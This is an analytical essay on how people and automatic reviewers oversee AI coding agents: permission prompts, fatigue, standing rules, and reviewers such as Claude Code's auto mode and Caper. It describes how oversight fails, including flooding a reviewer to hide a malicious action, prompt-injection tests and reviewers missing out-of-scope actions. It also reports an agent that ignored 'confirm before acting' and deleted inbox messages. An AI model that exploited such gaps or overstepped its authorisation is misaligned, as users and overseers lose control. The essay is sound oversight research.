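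Mistaken refusals can change whether a prompt is worth showing. If the user refuses 3% of safe actions and each refusal sets the agent back five minutes, the prompt adds another 0.15 minutes of delay on average. The total delay is then 0.35 minutes, so the prompt is no longer worthwhile even for the user who catches 17%.

For most real actions, *p* and *L* are guesses. If danger were ten times as likely, the prompt would save a minute even at a 5% catch rate. The rule is therefore more useful for ranking actions than for deciding close cases. It also treats one disaster as equivalent to many small delays, which is wrong for a firm that would not survive losing its database. For such a firm, *L* should be larger than the time needed to rebuild the database.

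### Each prompt can weaken the next

The calculation so far leaves out any effect that prompts have on each other. Suppose an agent shows 50 routine prompts and then asks to delete a database. The deletion has a 1% chance of being a mistake, and a mistake would again lose 20,000 minutes, so the expected loss is 200 minutes. A user who catches 17% of mistakes saves 34 of those minutes on average, while one who catches 5% saves only 10.

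If the routine prompts caused that whole decline, they removed 24 minutes of protection in total, or about half a minute each. That is more than twice the time each interruption visibly takes, and more than the 0.34 minutes each routine prompt could save at best.

A fuller rule adds this hidden cost to the right-hand side:

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W* + Σ Δ*h*ⱼ × *p*ⱼ × *L*ⱼ.

For each later prompt *j*, the last term multiplies how much the present prompt lowers the catch rate, Δ*h*ⱼ, by the average loss at stake in that later prompt. A trivial prompt therefore does the most harm when a later prompt concerns something serious.

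The half-minute figure is only an illustration, since the prompts may not have caused all of the decline in Anthropic's trial. Overnight recovery also limits how long the prompts' effect lasts.

### A model of limited attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer whose attention runs out. A program scores the risk of each action that an agent proposes, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to the reviewer. She is perfect for her first *C* reviews. After that, each review lowers her catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%:

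*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far. With a capacity of 25, she reaches the minimum after 65 reviews.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding actions, which he had labelled by hand as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
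|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, reviewing every action is always worse than the best setting, because safe actions use up attention that dangerous ones need. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline in attention and is not direct evidence about real people. The testers in Anthropic's trial did much worse than the simulated reviewer, both early and late. The actions in the simulation were also unusually risky, since 83 of the 125 needed approval or blocking. In ordinary work, more of the prompts would be for safe actions, so the best share of actions to send for review would probably be much lower than 64%.

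An attacker could exploit limited attention by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews. If the program sends her 88% of the harmless actions, she has done about 44 reviews when the malicious one arrives, and she approves it 40% of the time. If the program sends her 26%, she has done 13 and catches it. Sending fewer actions starts to fail as a protection at about 100 harmless actions, so it makes the attack take more work but doesn't prevent it.

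Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky, using language models to play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer. Their agreement on the 125 actions was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Their instructions probably produced much of that disagreement, so 0.52 is a poor estimate of how much people would agree. People do disagree about some commands, though, as players of the browser game did.

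### Scheduling checks to save time

During a long task, a user may want to check the agent's progress even when no single action needs approval. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents. Seven participants disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, participants usually looked through the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

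The researchers built a model that schedules checks to keep the total time as short as possible. It assumes that the agent gets step *m* right with probability *q*ₘ and that one error makes every later step wrong. If the user has verified everything up to step *i*, the chance that the work is still right after step *j* is *q*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *q*ⱼ. The expected time to finish, if the next check comes after step *j*, is

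*T*(*i*, *j*) = check + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [search + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step *j*. The model works backwards from the last step to find the best schedule. Frequent checks take time themselves, while rare ones leave more steps to search and redo after an error.

In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.54%. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. These checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent made a mistake early and by 2% when it made one in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it made one late.

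The model optimises for time rather than security. Its checks come after a step and rely on the agent being able to redo the work, but checking a payment after it has gone through is too late. The irreversible step is often the last one, such as placing an order once the cart is full, and intermediate checks helped least with late errors. The simulated agents also made errors in six of each person's seven tasks. If only one action in 10,000 went wrong instead, a schedule based on time would almost always leave the check until the end, however destructive the action.

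For future work, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model's costs and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Most participants (83%) agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, but the experiment measured how long tasks took, not how much harm the checks prevented.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either make their own choice first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

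When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who faced one of three forms of friction. The three forms did not differ detectably, so a simple wait may work about as well as deciding first. But even with friction, people found the right ingredient only 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, while people without AI found it 49% of the time. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, friction made no difference to accuracy.

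The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. So the fact that 81% of participants in Zhou and colleagues' study preferred intermediate checks is weak evidence that the checks would help people catch dangerous actions more often.

Later tests give less reason to think that deciding first protects people. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged the likely guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. The AI was right about two and wrong about the third. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and an AI that was good at diagnosing them.

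| Experiment and measure | Saw the AI's answer first | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues: own judgement right, AI wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Agudo and colleagues: right when confirming or changing the AI's wrong answer | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Agudo and colleagues: own judgement right in both cases, AI right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Everett and colleagues: average diagnostic score | 85% | 82% |

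The people who decided first had not yet seen the AI's wrong answer, so the large gap in the first row shows how badly such an answer can mislead people. After they saw it, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, and their remaining advantage over the other group could be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong verdict, and more chose a "medium" probability of guilt.

The difference between the doctors' average scores could also be due to chance, but those who saw the AI's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that a doctor's initial opinion influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. If a security assistant were influenced in the same way, a user who gave her opinion first might hear it repeated as if it were an independent one.

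Other forms of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. People who first had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps, but neither group did reliably better than people who had no exercise. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with the help of AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of those recommendations on people's judgements.

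Order may still matter when people have other information on which to base an opinion. *First Impressions* reports that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they saw the summary first, and less when they had already read other people's reviews. When an agent is making a purchase, the software could ask how much the user expects to pay before it shows the total. The user could then compare the total with their own estimate, but none of these experiments tested this.

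### Delays, typing and audits

A short delay is easy to justify if it makes people look at the right fact, as a five-second delay with a moving highlight did in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment. In the example with an average loss of two minutes, five more seconds would save as much time as they take if they raised the catch rate by about four percentage points.

Typed confirmation loses less of its effect over many repetitions than a bright colour does, but it also leads people to refuse harmless requests. If it caused 34 more mistaken refusals per 100 safe actions, as in the same researchers' game experiment, and each took five minutes to put right, the user would lose 1.7 minutes per prompt. Even catching every dangerous action would save only two minutes, before counting the time spent typing. Typing makes much more sense for the database deletion, where 200 minutes are at stake.

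Auditors can penalise users who approve requests carelessly. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) describe two designs in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*. Polymorphic dialogs keep changing the form of the required answer and delay the user's response. Audited dialogs warn the user that someone else will review her answers. *Using reinforcement to strengthen users' secure behaviors* reports that people responded more thoughtfully to polymorphic dialogs, and more thoughtfully still when auditors penalised unreasonable answers.

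Audits are most useful when the loss from a bad approval would fall on someone other than the person approving. They suit workplaces better than homes, where there is usually nobody to do the auditing. Penalties may lead people to refuse anything doubtful, which increases false alarms. *Using reinforcement to strengthen users' secure behaviors* proposes rewarding secure behaviour instead and reports user studies in which this worked.

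### Undo can replace some prompts

Undo reduces the loss instead of relying on the user to prevent it. If a user can restore deleted work in ten minutes, a prompt before the deletion saves almost no time. If 1 in 10,000 deletions is harmful and users catch 17% of those when prompted, each prompt saves an average of 0.00017 minutes, less than a thousandth of the time it takes to answer.

But the user has to notice the damage while she can still reverse it. In the original example, the prompt isn't worthwhile if she does so in at least about 41% of cases. She could plausibly notice a missing folder that often. This is less certain for a changed figure in a spreadsheet, since programmers left most silent faults unfixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

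Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the circumstances. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to an earlier saved version, which can destroy hours of work if the programmer has unsaved changes but otherwise does little harm. Anthropic says that auto mode now has information about any unsaved work before it evaluates such a command. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing in the permission prompt whether the user could recover from the action. This could help her decide which prompts need the most attention, provided the software assesses recoverability correctly.

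### Too much friction can lead users to switch it off

The strongest practical objection to friction is that users can often avoid it. In its August figures for Claude Code, Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched to a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions an agent runs. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. About half of active command-line users have written rules that allow certain commands, and many of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

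These figures may include users who turned prompts off for reasons other than annoyance, such as working in a disposable workspace or wanting the agent to work overnight. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic also reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, towards skipping the checks entirely.

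Users who switch prompts off lose the valuable ones along with the trivial ones. If a quarter of users did this and never saw the prompt before the database deletion, it would save an average of about 26 minutes per deletion instead of 34, even if everyone else stayed fully alert. A designer who adds a marginally useful prompt should therefore also count the users who may switch prompts off because of it.

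One approach is to interrupt users only for actions that are hard to reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval system that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and asks the user about the rest. It classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether the user could undo them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, a system that asked only about irreversible actions would prompt the user about eight times in 1,000 actions.

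A sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically allowing actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But a misconfigured sandbox could expose the user to harm without any prompt.

If an assistant interrupts users only before irreversible acts, it can miss some that look routine. For example, an agent can leak a password by reading a file and sending an ordinary-looking message, and deleting the message doesn't undo the leak. Users may also catch few dangerous actions even when prompts are rare, because of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that seldom appear. But each prompt would have more at stake, so it could be worth the interruption even with a low catch rate.

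### What current products ask before acting

Purchases have some of the most explicit checks. OpenAI's Dots require a face or fingerprint scan, which prevents the agent from approving its own purchase but doesn't show that the user read the total. Claude Duet sends a separate payment request, while Meta's Muse asks the user to authorise a plan. If one approval covers the whole plan, the user may approve it before the agent knows the exact price.

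Checks on messages and deletions depend more on the product and its settings. Dots follow whatever rules the user has written, and Muse can send email under an authorised plan. In Claude Code's manual mode, a harmless edit and a serious deletion can produce similar prompts.

Anthropic's published rules for auto mode come closer to reserving friction for actions that could cause serious harm. Auto mode's reviewer is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans.

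Under the strictest rule, the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This adds a lot of friction, but it affects few legitimate actions as long as the reviewer can distinguish outside destinations from trusted ones. Anthropic says the reviewer now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

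If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. Requests at that point are probably more likely than usual to be dangerous, so the interruption is easier to justify. But the user may have left the agent alone for hours, and would need to work out what it had been trying to do before judging the requests.

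## Can standing rules or automatic review replace the user's checking?

Instead of answering each permission prompt, a user can set standing rules in advance for what the agent may do, or leave the decision to automatic review by a second model. Claude Code and Codex combine the two approaches.

### How standing rules work

The user sets a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each class of actions, such as spending money or deleting files. The software intercepts each action the agent proposes, checks which rules apply, and then runs the action, blocks it or shows a permission prompt. In a prototype by Yan, the strictest matching rule wins, and the software asks the user if no rule matches.

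A rule protects the user only if something other than the agent enforces it. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Many products let users write rules in ordinary language, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that these rules often rely on the agent's compliance, which prompt injection can undermine.

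Even when software enforces a rule, it has to recognise which actions the rule covers. Yan had a model sort tools into categories from their names and descriptions, then simulated "never" rules. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

Rules also tend to loosen over time. Each click on "always allow" adds to what an agent may do, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found only two products that let users narrow those permissions. Some rules are broad from the start. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allow every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any code it can write.

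### Most people chose "ask"

In August 2026, Yan tested whether people would set rules that protected them. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

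One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on actions that an automatic reviewer escalated. A third group set four rules before the day began, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

| | Approved every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
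| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with standing rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automatic review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

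Most of the rules left the decision to the user. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 that the tasks required.

A "never" rule for private information would not have blocked any requested actions in this experiment, because both actions of that kind were unrequested. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. If everyone had, the group would have blocked about 54% of unrequested actions, roughly the same as with automatic review. But people could not know that both actions would be unrequested when they set the rules, and "ask" is a sensible answer to a question as broad as whether an assistant may ever read private information.

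Of the software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Ruling things out may be easier in a survey than in practice, and these practitioners may know more about the risks than Yan's participants did. Even so, 22.4% said they refused blanket permissions and preferred to be asked each time.

It is unclear why the group with rules approved so much when prompted. The most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But if every action blocked by a "never" rule counted as a refusal, the approval rate would still be 58%. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't test that explanation.

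### The reviewer flagged all seven, and people approved nearly half

The automatic reviewer in Yan's experiment was a language model that saw the task and each proposed action. It allowed eight actions and escalated ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Users made the final decision, and they approved the unrequested actions in 142 of 308 prompts (46.1%), so those actions went ahead even though the reviewer had escalated them.

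Blocking all ten actions would have stopped every unrequested one, but also three of the 11 required actions: booking the ride, moving a promotional email to the bin and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The user could easily have done the last two herself, but without the ride she might have missed her flight.

A clearer prompt might have helped. The reviewer's prompts used the same wording as those for every other action, so users could not tell from them that this action was not part of their request. People knew only that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. Adding "This was not part of your request" would be a simple change to test.

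Some approvals were probably not mistakes. In the automatic-review group, 84% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group's approval rate falls to about 40%. Some people may also have been happy to buy travel insurance for $12. The experiment measured whether people kept the assistant to its task, which is only a rough guide to whether they would stop something dangerous.

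The day was scripted, sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and no real money or data was at risk. Yan was the sole author, although the analysis followed a plan registered in advance. Yan also added people later only to the group with standing rules, so assignment to groups was partly non-random. Among the 94 people who remained from the original random assignment, that group did even worse, blocking 25 points less than the group that approved everything. The late recruits don't explain the result, but only 16 of the 94 had set rules.

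### How an automatic reviewer decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, many actions never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic, the software automatically allows file reads and searches, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. It also applies the user's own narrow "allow" rules, but not those broad enough to let the agent run any code.

For everything else, the reviewer checks the proposed action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user has authorised. It is meant to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

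The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. This stops the agent from arguing to it for a bad action and keeps most hidden instructions away from it. A separate check scans incoming content for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

Codex's reviewer skips routine actions inside the sandbox, according to OpenAI's documentation. When the main agent asks to leave the sandbox, the reviewer, a second agent, considers the user's intent, the surrounding context, the security policy and the likely impact. The sandbox therefore has to contain any harm from the actions that the reviewer skips.

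In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to repeated approval, a model reviewer that users have little or no control over. Claude Code and Codex let users customise the reviewer's policy, but to do so users have to anticipate the reviewer's mistakes.

### Evidence from real sessions and planted attacks

Auto mode far outperformed the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's trial, but the trial used planted commands. To study real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

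Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each had 1,000 sessions, with serious harm in six sessions per mode. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, serious harm would appear in 6.3% and 2.4% of flagged sessions, even though auto mode had not reduced it. Anthropic does not report how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

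The users also chose their own mode. Some may have followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. Auto mode sessions may have run longer, which would bias the comparison against auto mode. The results are encouraging for auto mode but are weak evidence that it caused the difference.

Outside testing avoids some of these problems. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of that improvement could come from fixing the attacks Apollo had shared, but the reviewer also improved on a separate set Anthropic never saw. In that set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously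 missed and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught. The announcement has no information on whether false alarms increased.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because only 0.09% succeeded against those models without it. The results for Codex are more informative. Attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so review and the restrictions that came with it seem to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

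Auto mode became the default on most paid plans in August 2026, and Anthropic has since extended it to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many users will therefore rely on automatic review without having chosen it.

### A reviewer can't apply a rule it has never been given

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic permission reviewers in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. The agent tried to delete someone else's files, and the reviewer approved.

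Across the tasks, the reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a colleague reading the same request might have made the same mistakes.

The researchers then added to each request a statement of whose files or jobs the agent could change, in which environment and for which component. They had the reviewers judge the same actions with and without the statement.

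| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the statement | Authorised actions blocked, without and with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

The statement reduced both kinds of error, which simply making the reviewer stricter could not have done. Stronger models did not reliably help. One seemed to improve Claude Code's results, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and the product treats such a refusal as a block.

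The statement helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statement included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the researchers had taken the statements from the answer key, which made them complete and correct. A user who forgets to mention a limit in her request could easily forget to put it in a standing rule too.

Even with the rule, the reviewer made some errors. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the statement, it correctly rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but still approved 16 of them, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible.

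Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own reviewer. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Judging a command by what it does

Clear permission doesn't help a reviewer that can't tell what a command will do. `make clean && make`, like `cargo build`, could be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another.

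*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command in a container with no network access, and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and what it tries to send. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

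The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file. Each task was paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command.

| What the reviewer had to go on | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | None |
| Auto mode's usual information | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer, conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
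| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When Caper's reviewer could not see a command's effects, it prevented much of the harm but also blocked most of the matching harmless cases. Having the model predict the effects prevented slightly more harm but did not change the number of false alarms. Running the command almost eliminated the false alarms, because the reviewer could then see that the harmless tool had not touched the important files.

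Caper's advantage was smaller on 682 broader coding tasks, where 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no reviewer. The researchers ran auto mode with models from other companies, so these results don't measure the error rates of Anthropic's product. They also built the hidden-harm tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper in Claude Code, using the same models, harm on those tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap.

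The method works only for actions that can first be tried in a container, which rules out emails and payments. Malicious code could also detect the container and delay any harmful action until later, which neither set of tasks tested. Even with an exact list of the files a command would delete, a reviewer still has to work out whether the user wanted them deleted.

### The case for keeping people involved

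In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026), Peiran Wang, Ying Li and Yuan Tian argue that agents can't be secure without human participation, mainly because only the user knows what she intended. Her request is usually imprecise, and some of the information needed to settle an unclear case is only in her head. Better models would not remove this problem, because that information isn't in anything they can read.

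One argument against automatic review is that using one language model to guard another is circular, because an attacker who can mislead the agent with hidden instructions may be able to mislead the reviewer in the same way. A rule that confines an agent to one folder leaves much less room for manipulation, since ordinary software can check every file access against it.

Last, they argue that industry practice supports them. They surveyed 21 products as of April 2026 and found none that automatically checked an agent's actions against the user's stated task. That count needs updating, because auto mode and Codex's reviewer both take into account what the user authorised. Google has also added a "user alignment critic" to Chrome, a separate model that, according to Google Cloud, vetoes the browser agent's actions when they do not fit the user's original goal. Anthropic had already described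 auto mode in March, so the count may have been incomplete from the start.

The argument about missing information is much stronger, and Yang and colleagues' results support it. But those results also suggest that the user need not approve each action. She can supply the missing information at the start, when she is thinking about the task, and the agent may then never propose the action she would have had to refuse. Wang, Li and Tian similarly want software to look for ambiguities in a request and ask about them before the agent begins.

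A user may also fail to use what only she knows when a prompt appears. Before Yan's simulated day, participants said which kinds of action they would never want the assistant to take. When 56 such actions later came up under "ask" rules, participants approved 24 of them. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds. But a system that learned its rules from these approvals could turn a careless one into a permanent permission, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

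Developers can protect an automatic reviewer by hiding untrusted content from it, as Anthropic does, but that content may include facts the reviewer needs. Yang and colleagues tested models that had been told the permitted scope. The models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they saw only the command, which identified the job by number, and 4% when they could also see earlier output showing whose job it was. Ordinary software could look up the job's owner and pass on only that fact, which might protect the reviewer while still giving it the information it needs.

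### Does filtering leave people fresher or less ready?

Automatic review could make people better at handling the prompts that remain. In the earlier example, Anthropic's two-stage reviewer would stop about 12 of 1,000 actions. If it sent those 12 to the user, two-thirds of her prompts would involve real danger, compared with 1% if she were asked about every action. She would have less reason to tire, as Turan's simulation assumes, and the prevalence effect should be weaker.

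On the other hand, she might be less prepared. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that automation can leave people responsible for rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice they need to handle them. She may also have lost track of what the agent has done, and the requests that reach her may be the ones the reviewer found hardest.

Yan's experiment is the closest to a test with real people. The automatic-review group saw ten prompts instead of 18, and 70% of them concerned unrequested actions, compared with 39% for the group that saw everything. The automatic-review group still approved slightly more unrequested actions, although the difference is small enough to be chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that fewer, more relevant prompts make people more careful. The session was too short for much fatigue to build up, so the experiment barely tests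 the benefit of sparing someone hundreds of prompts a day.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to manual approval or automatic review for several weeks of their own work, then show both groups the same simulated dangerous request. Half of the prompts could include the reviewer's reason for concern, to test whether an explanation makes up for lost familiarity with the task. The researchers would also have to count the dangerous actions that the reviewer allowed, because even an attentive user can't stop an action she isn't shown.

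## Does long use of assistants weaken people's own vigilance?

Experiments on agents and chatbots usually last a single session, but people use these assistants for months or years. Over that time, they could become worse at catching dangerous actions. Their attention may fade during each session, as it seemed to among Anthropic's testers. They may come to trust the agent more, and so check it less and loosen its settings. Or they may lose their ability to recognise a threat.

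An employee who approves a forged invoice on a Friday afternoon may have been inattentive, trusted the assistant too much or lost the skill to spot forgeries, and the error looks the same in each case. If she would have caught it on Monday morning, the problem was attention. If she would have caught it after hearing that the assistant had recently made a serious mistake, the problem was trust. Skill loss is the likely cause only if she would have spotted the forgery two years ago but would now miss it even when rested, suspicious and working without the assistant.

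### Complacency and the ironies of automation

In a 1983 paper on industrial control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill and an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing, but people get both mainly by doing the work themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) cite another of her points, that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain. A more reliable assistant could therefore leave the person supervising it less able to catch its mistakes.

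In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed complacency to how people divide their attention, not to a loss of skill. People have limited attention, and when automation has worked well they shift some of it to tasks that seem to need it more. Complacency therefore appears mainly when people have other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. On this account, a programmer who only watches her agent should catch more problems than one who answers email at the same time, but people use agents largely so that they can do other things.

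### Permission settings loosen over time

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic adds that 5% let the agent run every shell command and another 43% let it run any code in a programming language such as Python, which has much the same effect. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited power, or only of those who wrote a rule, in which case about half did.

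The share of people with a rule could have grown without anyone becoming more careless, because a rule stays in the settings until someone deletes it. One that a user wrote in a hurry still counts months later.

Old rules can also return unexpectedly. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones but leaves them in the settings, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Suppose she once allowed all Python commands. If she leaves auto mode to review a high-stakes change herself, as Anthropic recommends, those commands will run without a prompt or an automatic check.

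### Experienced users interrupt more often

In February 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

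That would be a better use of attention, but there are more ordinary explanations. A user who sees every prompt can object by refusing one. Once she has turned prompts off, she has to interrupt instead, so interruptions could rise even if her attention stayed the same or fell. The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

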